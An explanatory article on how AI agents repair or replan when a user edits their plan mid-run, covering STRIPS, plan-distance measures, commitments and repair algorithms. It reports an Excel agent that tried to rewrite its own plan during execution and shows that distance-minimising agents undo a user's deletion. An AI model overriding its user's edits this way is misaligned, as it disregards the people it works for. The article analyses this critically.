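# When Users Edit an Agent's Plan Mid-Execution: Repairing the Plan or Replanning

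## What happens when a user edits a plan the agent is already carrying out?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Many agents first write a plan, which is the set of steps they intend to take towards a goal, with any order and dependencies among them. Some let the user change the plan, and a few allow changes after the work has begun. A user edit, as the term is used here, is when the user deletes, adds, moves or rewrites a step while the agent is partway through the plan.

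An edit can leave the plan unable to reach its goal. The agent can then adapt the plan it has (plan repair) or make a new one from the current state (replanning). Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that deals with finding sequences of actions, have studied both for decades, mostly in cases where something went wrong in the world. Experiments in which a person changes the plan during a run are recent and few, so the basic concepts come mainly from formal definitions and descriptions of working systems.

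### Steps, preconditions and effects

The classic description of a step comes from STRIPS, a planning program that the Stanford Research Institute built for a mobile robot in the early 1970s. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give every action a precondition, which must hold before the action can run, and two lists of effects. The add list holds the facts that the action makes true, and the delete list holds the facts that it makes false. If S is the set of facts true now, then running an action a whose precondition holds in S produces

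S′ = (S \ delete(a)) ∪ add(a).

For instance, to go through a door from room 1 to room 2, the robot must be in room 1 and the door must connect the two rooms. The action deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. A plan is valid if each step's preconditions hold when that step begins and the goal holds at the end.

These lists determine which steps depend on others. One step depends on another if it needs a fact that the other adds and no step in between deletes. A step has an open precondition if no earlier step or existing fact supplies something it needs. Fikes and colleagues recorded this in a "triangle table", where each step's column shows which of its effects survive the later steps and which of those the later steps use. The table therefore shows why each step is in the plan.

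### A price report and three edits

Take an agent that is preparing a report on competitors' prices. Its plan has eight steps, and it has finished two of them.

| Step | What the agent does | Needs | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | List competitors | – | executed |
| s2 | Fetch this year's prices | s1 | executed |
| s3 | Fetch last year's prices | s1 | pending |
| s4 | Convert both sets of prices to euros | s2, s3 | pending |
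| s5 | Compute the changes in euros | s4 | pending |
| s6 | Draw a chart | s5 | pending |
| s7 | Write a summary | s5 | pending |
| s8 | Email the report | s6, s7 | pending |

At this point the user opens the plan and makes one change. The original plan is the plan before this change, and the edited plan is the same plan with only this change applied.

If the user deletes s4, no step produces prices in euros. Step s5 needs those prices to compute changes in euros, so it now has an open precondition. If the user instead moves s8 in front of s7, the agent would email the report before writing the summary.

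The user might instead rewrite s1 to "European competitors only". That step has already run, and s2 has already fetched prices for every company on the old list. A program that only checked whether each pending step had its inputs would find no problem, because the list and this year's prices both exist. The remaining steps would run, and the finished report would cover the wrong companies.

### Where the agent keeps its plan

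How much of this an agent can detect depends partly on how it stores the plan. The simplest form is text in the model's context, the running transcript that the model reads before it acts. An agent can revise such a plan by writing another one further down, but the old version stays in the transcript. *DiffuPlan* (2026) describes an agent that overwrites the old text in place. It masks the part of the plan that needs changing, and the model fills the gap with the rest of the plan and the later search results in view. The agent itself requests these revisions, so the design doesn't show how it would treat a user's edit.

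Other agents keep the plan as a list outside the transcript and update it through a tool. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for Microsoft Excel. The plan sits in its own pane, where users can add, remove, reorder and rewrite steps, and the agent marks each step as pending, in progress or done. In early trials, a single agent planned and did the spreadsheet work, and it sometimes tried to edit the plan while carrying it out. Kumar and colleagues therefore split the job between two agents. The one that carries out the plan can read it and update the status of its steps, but has no tool for rewriting them.

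*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype of the same name for web and coding tasks, which also uses a list. Each step has a title, a plain-language details field and the name of the sub-agent that will do it, and a controlling agent tracks the current step. The format has no field for dependencies. If the price report were stored this way, only the wording of s5 would connect it to s4, and the model would have to infer the connection.

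AMBIPOM, the prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), shows the plan as a graph. Each node is a subtask and each edge is a data dependency, so deleting s4 would visibly cut the links that run from s2 and s3 to s5. When the user deletes a node by hand, ordinary code removes it without using a language model. When the user types a request instead, the planning model regenerates the whole plan or just the part the user selected. A direct edit therefore produces exactly the plan as the user edited it, including any faults, while a typed request produces a plan based on the model's interpretation of what the user meant.

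### Repair and replanning

Plan repair produces a valid plan by adapting the existing one. After the user deletes s4, a repair might keep the remaining steps but change s5 so that it computes percentage changes in each competitor's own currency. Replanning sets the old plan aside and searches for any sequence of steps that leads from the current state (a competitor list and this year's prices are in hand) to the goal. The new plan may closely resemble the old one, but replanning isn't designed to preserve that similarity.

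Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, describe repair and replanning with one formula. A plan Π solves a problem ⟨I, G⟩, where I is the initial state and G the set of goals. When the world changes, the problem becomes ⟨I′, G′⟩, and the planner must find a new plan Π′ that solves it subject to a set of constraints ψ from the old plan. The planner starts afresh if ψ is empty and tries to keep the old actions if ψ requires similarity. The constraints can also include commitments, such as a result that another agent is waiting for.

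Talamadupula and colleagues call all of these "replanning", a common but confusing usage in the field. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) contrast replanning from scratch with adapting the existing plan, and their terms are more useful here.

One reason the 2014 paper gives for keeping the old plan, even if a new one would reach the goal, is that someone may have to explain the changes to a human supervisor. A plan with fewer changes needs less explaining. The same reason applies to a user who has just read the plan and corrected one line of it.

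### How an edit differs from a cancelled flight

When an airline cancels a flight that a travel agent's plan relied on, or a web page fails to load, the state I in the formula above becomes I′, and the old plan no longer fits it. A user who deletes s4 instead changes Π but not the state of the world, so the agent still has its competitor list and its prices. The formula has no place for a plan that someone altered from outside. One could add the edit to ψ as an extra constraint, such as "do not convert currencies", but somebody first has to decide which constraint the edit expresses.

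That decision matters because an edit is evidence of what the user wants. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, calls user edits a "high-fidelity" signal that can update an agent's record of goals, constraints and preferences. Edits can also give the agent knowledge it lacks. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a laptop charger. The agent plans to look on Amazon, and the user corrects the step because they know that only the manufacturer officially sells it. A cancelled flight is not evidence of what the traveller wants, so an agent can sensibly look for another way to the same destination. If it responds to an edit in the same way, it may bring back what the user took out.

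The evidence is often thin, though. At least three explanations fit the single click that deletes s4. The user may already know that all the prices are in euros. They may want each competitor's prices in its own currency, in which case s5 should change too. Or they may have thought the conversion was cosmetic and not noticed that s5 relied on it, in which case the edit is a mistake. Moving the email ahead of the summary is just as ambiguous. The chart may be urgent and the summary able to follow in a second message, or the user may have dragged the wrong line.

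In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in written corrections. Users often say what is new without saying which parts of the existing work to keep, and the agent may regenerate far more than it needs to, repeating work or losing progress. They also watched six people use an early prototype of their system, which operates graphical interfaces from screenshots. The participants struggled to understand proposed plans and revisions, and several were unsure how marking up a screenshot would affect the underlying plan. The sample was small and came from one university, but all six had used such tools before, so it would be optimistic to assume that ordinary users foresee what their edits break.

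### From robot monitors to editable plans

The earliest of these systems dealt only with surprises in the world. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX, the program that supervises the robot while it carries out a plan. Before every action, PLANEX finds the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps can succeed, given the facts now true, and continues from there. It therefore skips steps whose results already exist and repeats steps that failed. If no such point exists, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

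Fikes works through a scenario in which the robot must push three boxes together. It finds two of them already side by side, so it skips the step that would have joined them. Then it detects that a door it had recorded as open is closed. STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors to fetch the third box, and once that box is in the right room, PLANEX returns to the original plan for the final push. In the 1972 account, Fikes and colleagues observe that a short sequence of new actions is typically enough to return to the original plan.

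In the price report, if a crash destroyed this year's prices after s2, a monitor like PLANEX would find that the competitor list survived, run s2 again and carry on, as the user would want. But if the user deletes s4, the conversion step, the monitor finds no point from which the edited plan can succeed, because nothing supplies prices in euros. It then calls the planner, which searches for an action that supplies them and puts the conversion step back, because the method cannot distinguish a missing result from an unwanted one.

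Later work still tried to preserve the existing plan, though researchers disagreed about the value of doing so. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues trace the idea through 1990 research on "minimal perturbation" and through Casper, a spacecraft control system that fixed flaws in its plan one at a time until the plan was acceptable. Others preferred to drop a failing plan and compute a new one. In 2006, Fox and colleagues introduced the term "plan stability" for how little a revision changes the existing plan. They borrowed the word "stability" from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). Fox and colleagues considered revisions prompted by a difference between the expected and observed state of the world, or by a change of goals. The 2025 comparison still attributes failures to outside events and the actions of other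 agents.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) finds that the first widely used designs for language-model agents share the assumption that the user's part ends with the initial request. These agents can criticise their own output or replan when a step fails, but they have no model of a user whose intent changes during execution. In 2025, Magentic-UI let users edit the plan before the run started and pause the run to adjust upcoming steps.

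The system that Venkatesan and colleagues published in July 2026 is designed for corrections made during a run. It divides the plan into executed and pending steps, and revisions can change only the pending steps. They tested it by rerunning 26 computer tasks that the agent had failed or only partly completed on its own, this time with human help in the form of written guidance, marked-up screenshots and direct edits to the plan. With about two interventions per task, 17 of the 26 became full successes and 6 became partial ones. The paper's first author made the interventions, and Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper bound on what such corrections can achieve. They don't report a separate figure for plan edits, since the result combines all three kinds of help.

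Commercial tools lag behind these prototypes. The popular programming tools Cursor and VSCode display a plan while the agent works, but Kumar and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, most tools with a visible plan did not let users edit it in place. Users of those tools have to type the change as a message, and the model must then infer which steps it applies to.

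## How do we measure how much a plan has changed?

Plan distance is a number for how much two plans differ. Fox and colleagues defined the version that later work builds on. For an old plan Π and a new plan Π′, it adds the number of steps found only in the old plan to the number found only in the new one:

D(Π, Π′) = |Π \ Π′| + |Π′ \ Π|.

A low distance means high plan stability, and a distance of zero means that the plans contain the same steps. Repeated steps count separately, so a plan that fetches a page three times is at distance 2 from an otherwise identical plan that fetches it once.

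Two steps count as the same only if their labels match. In formal planning, a label is the name of an action plus the objects it acts on, such as "load package0 truck0". Swapping the truck adds 2 to the distance, because it removes one step and adds another. When an agent writes its steps as ordinary sentences, somebody has to decide whether "Draw a chart" and "Make a graph" are the same step. The formula also gives every step equal weight, so changing the recipient of an email adds as much to the distance as changing the colour of a chart.

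Talamadupula and colleagues also use a one-sided count, |Π \ Π′|, which includes only the old steps that the new plan drops. They connect it with notifying other agents, who can have relied only on steps in the old plan. The full distance is better suited to explaining changes to a supervisor, who may ask about added steps as well as dropped ones.

Researchers designed the published measures for disruptions such as a broken truck or a missing driver. The figures below for the price report are hand calculations that apply the same definitions to a user edit.

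### Why change as little as possible?

In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula and colleagues summarise the reasons Fox and colleagues gave for valuing stability. Some are measurable, namely the time it takes to generate a plan and the quality of the result. A stable plan also puts less cognitive load on the people watching the activity and less strain on the system that carries it out, but these benefits are harder to measure.

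Talamadupula and colleagues call the effort of comparing an old plan with its replacement "reverification complexity". A revised plan for a planetary rover, for example, has to satisfy mission controllers on Earth and pass mechanical and electrical checks on board. A plan with fewer changes needs less checking. If the planner's model of the world is incomplete, engineers also run extra simulations to cover what the model leaves out, and they need fewer of these when the new plan is close to one they have already simulated.

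A user who has corrected a plan has likewise checked the steps they left alone, perhaps against facts the agent doesn't have. But an unchanged step can still fail if the steps around it change, as s5 does once s4 is gone.

### Similarity and commitments

In 2005, a year before Fox and colleagues published their definition, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati argued against similarity as a goal in a short paper in the *Poster Session* volume of ICAPS, a leading automated planning conference. They held that a revision should respect commitments, meaning the ways other people or agents have come to depend on the plan, and that keeping the plan the same was only "a crude heuristic" for doing that.

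In their example, a traveller called Romeo is on his way to a conference in Los Angeles when he learns that the hotel has burned down and the conference is off. A planner that keeps as much of the old plan as possible still sends him to Los Angeles. The trip serves a purpose if he has arranged to meet his friend Bob there, but the planner would send him even if he hadn't.

In another version the conference goes ahead, but Romeo has forgotten his sneakers and will walk only short distances. He has promised to meet Bob at a science museum at noon. If none of his other stops is near the museum, he can no longer walk there, so he has to change the plan to keep the appointment. A planner that tried to preserve the old steps would often miss the appointment.

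Cushing and Kambhampati represent a commitment as a goal and a reward for achieving it. The planner looks for the plan with the highest total reward minus the cost of its actions. It can break a commitment if keeping it would cost more than the reward, unless the reward is infinite, which makes the commitment compulsory. Other researchers had offered "user acceptance" as a reason for preserving a plan's structure, but Cushing and Kambhampati see this as another case of a planner failing to account for the people who depend on its plan. An edit fits this description well, since it shows the agent which part of the plan the user cares about.

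Similarity-constrained and commitment-sensitive replanning add different soft goals to the constraints ψ in the formula that Talamadupula and colleagues use. Similarity-constrained replanning adds a soft goal for each action in the old plan and penalizes the new plan for each one it omits. Commitment-sensitive replanning adds a soft goal for each fact that other agents rely on, regardless of which actions make it true. A restart leaves ψ empty.

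One planner can handle all three, so they can be compared directly. The comparison used 48 generated problems in a simulated warehouse, with 1 to 12 packages to move, in which packages fell off vehicles and vehicles broke down. The commitments were facts such as a forklift holding a package or a packager receiving one. The similarity-constrained version preserved the most actions but generally broke the most commitments. Some commitments broke because the planner had to change the actions that created them. Others broke because the world had changed, so actions that stayed in the plan no longer had the effect another agent needed.

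The simulation shows that a planner can score well on one aim and badly on the other. It can't show how often the two aims conflict in office work, because it gave every commitment the same weight and involved no people.

Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, propose a distance that lies somewhere between the two views. They use "commitment" more narrowly, to mean reusing the resources that the original plan used. For each new action a′, their method finds the most similar old action a. An object that the two actions share earns one point, an object of the same type earns half a point, and the same action name earns one. Dividing the points by the number of distinct objects and names in the pair gives a similarity, sim(a′, a). The distance is then

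c(Π′, Π) = (1/|Π′|) Σ min [1 − sim(a′, a)],

where the sum runs over the new actions and the minimum over the old ones.

In one example, a delivery's truck becomes unavailable. One repair replaces only the truck, and another replaces both the truck and the driver. Both repairs change the labels of all five actions, so each is at plan distance 10 from the old plan. The commitment distance is 0.270 if only the truck changes and 0.457 if the driver changes too.

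Another of their examples shows why this could matter. Agent A is due to drive a van to a city, where agent B will take it over for a road that trucks can't use. A's driver drops out, and the van turns out to be in a nearby village. The repair with the smaller plan distance (10) sends a new driver in a truck, which leaves B without a van and sets B back 368 time units. The alternative, with a plan distance of 14, sends the driver to fetch the van first. This takes A about 88 time units longer, but B can continue as planned.

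Babli and colleagues also argue that changes to a plan can confuse users and make them feel they have lost control. They call this argument informal, and tested only the claim about other agents. Their formula averages over the actions in the new plan, so it doesn't count removed actions, which is a problem for measuring edits. The price report without its email step would score 0 against the original, the same as an unchanged plan.

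### The distances after the user deletes s4

When the user deletes s4, six steps are pending in the original plan (s3 to s8) and five remain in the edited plan. The agent can continue in at least three ways. It can put s4 back. It can keep the deletion and rewrite s5 to work in local currencies. Or it can make a new plan, which in this example keeps only s3 and s8 and adds three steps, n1 to n3.

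| Response | Pending steps afterwards | Distance from original plan | Distance from edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore s4 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7, s8 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep the deletion, rewrite s5 | s3, s5′, s6, s7, s8 | 3 | 2 |
| Fresh plan | s3, n1, n2, n3, s8 | 7 | 6 |

An agent that minimises plan distance therefore undoes the user's edit, whether it measures from the original plan or the edited one. Restoring s4 reproduces the original plan exactly, so the distance from that plan is 0. Measured from the edited plan, restoring s4 adds 1 to the distance, while rewriting a step adds 2, because a rewrite counts as removing the old step and adding a new one.

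Rewriting a step is arguably a single change, but counting it that way still gives the agent no reason to prefer the user's version. Measured from the edited plan, keeping the deletion and restoring s4 each take one change. Measured from the original plan, restoring s4 leaves no changes, while keeping the deletion leaves two. The tie also disappears as soon as the deletion affects another step. If the chart's axis is in euros, the agent has to rewrite s6 as well as s5, so keeping the deletion takes two changes to the edited plan, while restoring s4 still takes one.

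### Changes of order

The formula treats a plan as a collection of steps and ignores their order. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that a plan that runs a₁ then a₂ is therefore at distance zero from one that runs a₂ then a₁, even if the two orders lead to different results.

This means the formula can't detect whether an agent has undone a move. Suppose the user moves s8, the email, before s7, the summary. The edited plan is at distance 0 from the original. If the agent then moves the email back, the result is at distance 0 from both plans, so the formula detects neither the user's edit nor its reversal.

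A simple remedy is to count the pairs of steps whose order is reversed between the old plan and the new one. With six pending steps, there are 15 pairs. Moving s8 in front of s7 reverses one of them, while moving it ahead of all the other pending steps reverses five. If the plans also contain different steps, the agent can count reversed pairs among the shared steps and report that number alongside the distance.

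Another option is to find the longest sequence of steps that appears in the same order in both plans, allowing gaps, and count the steps left over in each. This gives 2 for either move of s8, because s8 is left over once in each plan. It is the better measure of how many steps somebody moved, while the number of reversed pairs also reflects how far they moved them.

Neither measure can tell a harmless reordering from a harmful one. Swapping the chart and the summary reverses one pair, just as moving the email in front of the summary does, but the chart and the summary don't need each other. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest comparing the plans' causal links, which are the dependencies between steps:

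D_links(Π, Π′) = |CL(Π) △ CL(Π′)|,

where CL(Π) is the set of links in plan Π and △ picks out the links found in only one of the two plans. Swapping the chart and the summary leaves every link in place and scores 0. Moving the email in front of the summary breaks the link from s7 to s8 and scores 1. Link distance is therefore good for finding what an edit broke, but an agent still needs an order measure to respect the edit. If the user deliberately put the summary before the chart and the agent swapped them back, the link distance would be 0.

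### Other ways to count

Graph edit distance counts changes to both steps and links. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one graph into the other. For the price report, the graph has a node for each step, including the executed ones, and an edge for each dependency. Restoring s4 to the edited plan means inserting one node and three edges, a distance of 4. Rewriting s5 means relabelling one node and inserting two edges, from s2 and s3, a distance of 3. By this measure, rewriting s5, which keeps the user's edit, is a slightly smaller change than restoring s4.

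That preference isn't reliable either. Suppose the summary also quotes prices in euros, which gives s4 a second dependent step. Restoring s4 now takes 5 operations, because the agent must insert another edge. Respecting the deletion takes 6, because the agent must relabel s5 and s7 and connect each to s2 and s3. Undoing the deletion takes fewer operations again, even though the user made the same edit.

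The share of untargeted steps (those the user didn't edit) that the agent leaves unchanged is closer to what the user cares about. If the user deletes s4, five untargeted steps are still pending. An agent that restores s4 and leaves those five unchanged gets a perfect score, even though it has undone the user's only edit. The measure is therefore useful only alongside a separate check that the agent kept the edit.

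| Measure, from the edited plan | Restore s4 | Keep the deletion, rewrite s5 | Fresh plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps dropped (one-sided count) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes, with a rewritten step counted once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Graph edit distance | 4 | 3 | depends on its links |
| Untargeted steps unchanged | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the fresh plan, the count of 3 changes assumes that each new step replaces one of s5, s6 and s7.

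For plans built around appointments, we can also measure the share of booked slots that survive a revision. An itinerary that keeps four of its five bookings scores 80 per cent. This is a commitment measure, and it fits the examples Talamadupula and colleagues give, which include a non-refundable fare and an arranged meeting at an airport. It is little help with s4, however, because if a colleague is expecting the report at a set time, both restoring s4 and rewriting s5 can deliver it.

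### Treating the edit as a constraint

Every distance gives zero between a plan and itself. If the agent measures from the original plan, undoing the edit will therefore have the best possible score whatever the formula. If it measures from the edited plan, the result depends on the formula and on how many steps relied on the one that the user removed. A safer approach is to require the new plan to respect the edit, and to use distance only to choose among the plans that do:

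minimise D(Πₑ, Π′) over plans Π′ that reach the goal from the current state and satisfy e.

Here Πₑ is the edited plan and e is what the edit requires. If e forbids currency conversion, the agent can't restore s4, so it prefers rewriting s5 (distance 2) to using the fresh plan (distance 6). If no plan satisfies e, the edit conflicts with the goal, and the agent can ask the user about it.

Cushing and Kambhampati handle failures in a similar way. When Romeo's car won't start, his location and destination stay the same. A planner that checked only those would treat the old plan as valid and still have him drive. They therefore change the description of the driving action so that it no longer has any effect. Deleting s4 also leaves the state and the goal unchanged, so the agent has to record the edit somewhere else.

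It could instead give the edit a finite reward, as Cushing and Kambhampati do for most commitments, but then the agent may break the edit to avoid other changes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each unit of distance from the edited plan and w for breaking the edit. Restoring s4 has a penalty of 1 + w and rewriting s5 has a penalty of 2, so the edit survives only if w is greater than 1. If more steps had to be rewritten, w would have to be higher.

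The wording of e also matters. If e forbids only s4, the agent can add a step called "Put all prices in EUR", which has the same effect under a different label. A constraint on effects prevents this by forbidding any pending step that produces prices in euros. But if the user deleted s4 because the prices were already in euros, the agent needs a corrected record of the current state instead. With that correction, the requirements for s5 are met, and the agent can continue with the edited plan at distance 0.

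## Does repair keep more of a plan than replanning, and is it cheaper?

In experiments with working systems, repair usually keeps more of the plan than replanning does, and it often takes less time. But Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that in the worst case adapting a plan that is mostly right takes no less computation than making a new one, and that trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible can make the problem harder. The experiments involve disruptions, changed goals or the reuse of an old plan for a similar problem, and none of them involves a user editing the plan itself.

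### The worst case

Nebel and Koehler describe each step by its preconditions and effects, as STRIPS does. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general, which means that every known algorithm takes exponentially long on some cases. In their plan modification problem, the planner receives an old plan, a new problem and a number k, and must decide whether some plan solves the new problem while keeping at least k steps of the old plan.

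Modifying a plan is the same problem as planning from scratch when the old plan is empty and k is zero, so modification can't be easier in general. But an interrupted agent already has a plan for nearly the right problem, so one might expect modification to be easier in that case.

Nebel and Koehler show that repairing a plan is no faster than replanning in the worst case. Suppose a program could always adapt a plan quickly when the goal gains one extra condition. We could then start with an empty plan and no goal, and add the goal's conditions one at a time, adapting the plan after each. Repeating a fast method for small changes would therefore be a fast way to plan in general. The argument holds even if the program can discard any amount of the old plan.

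Their other main result concerns "conservative" modification, which keeps as many old steps as possible. They construct a problem where it is easy to find a plan but hard to find the one that keeps the most old steps. Roughly, the problem has 50 yes/no questions, with a yes card and a no card for each. The old plan throws away all 100 cards. The new goal requires at least one card for every question and adds conditions such as "the yes card for question 1 or the no card for question 3".

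A planner that starts afresh leaves out all the steps that throw cards away, so it has every card and meets every condition. A conservative planner has to keep as many of those steps as it can, so it can save only one card per question. It must choose the 50 cards so that all the conditions hold. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Nebel and Koehler prove that the difficulty remains even if the old and new goals differ by a single condition.

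Conservative modification is in a harder complexity class than planning only when planning is easy. If planning is already NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, modification is in the same class. The proof also covers only versions of the problem in which the surviving steps keep their order. Nebel and Koehler considered a version that ignores order, which is closer to plan distance, but found no case where it made an easy planning problem hard.

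A worst-case result also doesn't show what happens in typical cases, so Nebel and Koehler tested two programs that reuse old plans, SPA and MRL. SPA had to plan how to build a stack of eight blocks, starting from a plan for a different number of blocks. When all the blocks began on the table in both the old and new problems, reuse never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks were already stacked at the start of both problems, reuse was often slower, and adapting the old plan could take more than five times as long as making a new one.

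MRL saved time by reusing plans for handling email, but lost time on every blocks problem. The difference came from matching, in which the program works out which object in the old plan corresponds to which object in the new problem. Blocks are interchangeable, so many pairings are possible, whereas a message can't be paired with a mailbox. An agent whose user has just edited the plan can skip matching, because the old and new plans concern the same objects, but it still has to spend time adapting the old plan.

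Nebel and Koehler conclude that people adapt plans for two separate reasons. One is to save planning time, and a program should then keep old steps only where they help. The other is to change the plan as little as possible, for example after "user-initiated specification changes", and this may be worth extra planning time.

### Removing and adding steps

The simplest way to repair a plan is to remove steps that no longer work and add steps that fill the gaps. SPA treats planning as a search through a tree of unfinished plans, with the empty plan at the root. Each branch adds a step or a constraint. Planning from scratch starts at the root, while repair starts at the old plan, further down. From there, SPA can move down the tree by adding steps or constraints, or up by removing them.

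Suppose that, in the price report, the website with last year's prices goes offline before s3 runs. A repair would go like this:

1. Remove s3, which can no longer run.
2. Find what this breaks. Step s4 needs last year's prices, so it now has an open precondition.
3. Add a step that supplies the prices, such as fetching them from a web archive.
4. Check the new step's own preconditions, and add more steps if it needs them.
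5. If nothing can supply the prices, remove s4 as well and try to fill the larger gap.

If the archive has the prices, s4 to s8 stay unchanged. If every attempt fails, the program eventually removes all the pending steps, and repair becomes replanning.

Deciding which steps to remove is the hard part of repair. One rule removes the steps that seem likely to make the finished plan longer and gives the rest to an ordinary planner to complete. Such rules are estimates, because finding the largest set of steps that can survive is PSPACE-hard. Whether a step can stay depends on whether the gaps in the plan can be filled, so a program can't quickly find the largest set first and fill the gaps afterward. Nebel and Koehler therefore dispute the claim by PRIAR's designers that this earlier repair system modifies plans minimally. PRIAR used a fast procedure to choose which steps to keep, so it could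 not have been finding the largest possible set.

### Searching from the old plan

The repair method that Fox and colleagues tested in 2006 builds on LPG, a planner that Gerevini, Saetti and Serina (2003) describe. LPG uses local search, starting with a flawed plan and improving it through small changes. At each stage it picks a flaw, such as an open precondition, and compares the changes that would fix it. It might add a step that supplies the missing fact or remove the step that needs it. It usually makes the change that looks best, but sometimes chooses at random to avoid getting stuck.

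This planner becomes a repair method if its search starts from the old plan. If the plan has only a few flaws, a few changes may be enough, and the search never changes the steps that still work. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, this method produced more stable plans than replanning and found them more efficiently.

That is good evidence that a worst-case proof is a poor guide to ordinary performance. But local search stays near the old plan only because it starts there, and it can miss a smaller repair. Because it also makes random choices, a user who made the same edit to the same plan twice might get two different revisions.

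### Replacing part of a task hierarchy

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners organise a plan as a tree. The root is the overall task, and the planner uses recipes, called methods, to split each task into smaller ones until only actions are left. In the price report, a method might split the task "analyse prices" into s4 (convert to euros) and s5 (compute the changes).

If an action fails, the planner can replace the small task that produced it and leave the other branches of the tree unchanged. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* examines three algorithms that use the tree in different ways.

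When an action fails, IPyHOPPER goes back to the task that produced it and looks for another way to do that task from the current state. If none of the task's methods works, it moves up to a larger task. Once it finds a replacement, it simulates the rest of the plan. If another action fails in the simulation, it starts a new repair at that action.

SHOPFixer is also designed to replace as little of the tree as possible, but it records the dependencies between steps. This lets it find a future failure without simulating the plan and jump directly to an earlier decision that caused it. It checks the preconditions of both methods and actions. IPyHOPPER checks only those of actions, so it accepts every repair that SHOPFixer can produce and some that SHOPFixer would reject.

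REWRITE is closer to replanning. It creates a new planning problem in which any solution must begin with exactly the steps the agent has already executed. An ordinary HTN planner then solves this problem from the beginning. REWRITE has no mechanism for preserving the pending steps.

| Algorithm | Where it restarts | Treatment of executed steps | Tries to keep pending steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPyHOPPER | At the task behind the failed action, then at larger tasks | They stay done, but a failed task can start again | Yes |
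| SHOPFixer | At the task behind the first predicted failure, or at an earlier decision | They stay done, but a failed task can start again | Yes |
| REWRITE | At the root | The new plan must begin with them, and the methods must be able to produce the whole sequence | No |

These rules affect which problems an algorithm can solve. Suppose a task's method produces actions a, b and c, and c becomes impossible after a and b have run. Another method for the same task produces a′, b′ and c′. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer can start the task again, so the full sequence becomes a, b, a′, b′, c′. REWRITE rejects this sequence because no single method produces it.

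In a test with simulated satellites, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at a target. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer made the obvious repair, which was to calibrate it again. REWRITE could not find a valid plan because the methods in that test always put an observation between two calibrations.

The full experiment used 20 satellite problems, 20 planetary rover problems and 30 manufacturing problems. The researchers ran each problem 50 times, each time with one random disturbance at a random point in the plan, and stopped any run that took longer than 300 seconds. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired all the satellite plans, while REWRITE repaired between 60% and 85%. On the manufacturing problems, SHOPFixer and REWRITE succeeded every time. IPyHOPPER ran out of time on some of the larger problems, and its success rate fell to 72% on the worst.

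IPyHOPPER was generally the fastest on small problems because it does little bookkeeping. On larger problems, SHOPFixer's records of dependencies helped. On the last rover problem, for example, SHOPFixer repaired every plan, while IPyHOPPER repaired only 36%. REWRITE was usually the slowest because it had to work out again how to produce the steps the agent had already executed. However, according to the study, little should be read into REWRITE's speed because its designers had not yet tried to make it efficient.

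The experiment measured success and running time but not plan distance, so it is better evidence about how long repair takes than about how much of a plan it keeps.

### Guaranteeing the smallest change

None of the methods above guarantees the smallest possible change. Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, presented the first method that does. They translate the repair problem into an ordinary planning problem with new costs, so that the cheapest plan is also the one closest to the old plan. The costs are:

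- 0 for using a step from the old plan
- 1 for adding a new step, or for using an old step more times than the old plan did
- 1 for leaving out an old step

The translated problem has two stages so that omitted steps are counted. The planner first builds a plan that reaches the goal, then goes through every step of the old plan and adds 1 to the total cost for each step it didn't use. The total equals the plan distance defined earlier. For example, when the website with last year's prices goes offline and a fetch from the archive replaces s3, the total is 2, because the new plan omits one old step and adds one new one.

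Any planner that finds optimal plans can solve the translated problem, so the method doesn't need a special repair algorithm. In Saetti and Scala's experiments, it found minimum-distance repairs in many cases, and did so more effectively than replanning from scratch. It was also competitive with LPG-adapt, the version of LPG that repairs plans. Some problems can still be too hard to solve in a reasonable time, which is consistent with the worst-case results.

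The guarantee covers only plan distance. Because the new costs replace the ordinary ones, the closest plan may take longer to carry out or cost more money than a fresh one. Like any method that minimises plan distance, this one would restore s4 after the user deleted it, unless the new problem prevented it.

### A comparison on 700 disrupted trips

The most direct recent comparison is *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), which tested three methods on the same travel itineraries after making flights, hotels or attractions unavailable. The first set had 500 trips with one disruption each. A valid revision existed for 375 of them. In the other 125, a hotel that the traveller required was unavailable, so the correct response was to report that no valid itinerary existed. The second set had 200 trips, each with two or three simultaneous disruptions and a valid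 revision.

The replanning method, LLM–Z3, calls a language model once to extract the traveller's requirements. Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints, then builds a new itinerary without using the old one. The repair method, IPyHOPPER, turns the old itinerary into a task tree and replaces the affected parts without a language model. In the third method, the iTIMO adapter, a language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the old itinerary. Yuan and colleagues based this method on the editing task in iTIMO, a dataset for modifying travel itineraries.

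Yuan and colleagues counted a revision as successful if it met all the original requirements and avoided the unavailable items. For successful revisions, they measured the share of "slots" that stayed the same. A slot is a commitment such as the flight on a particular route, the hotel in a city or the attractions on a particular day.

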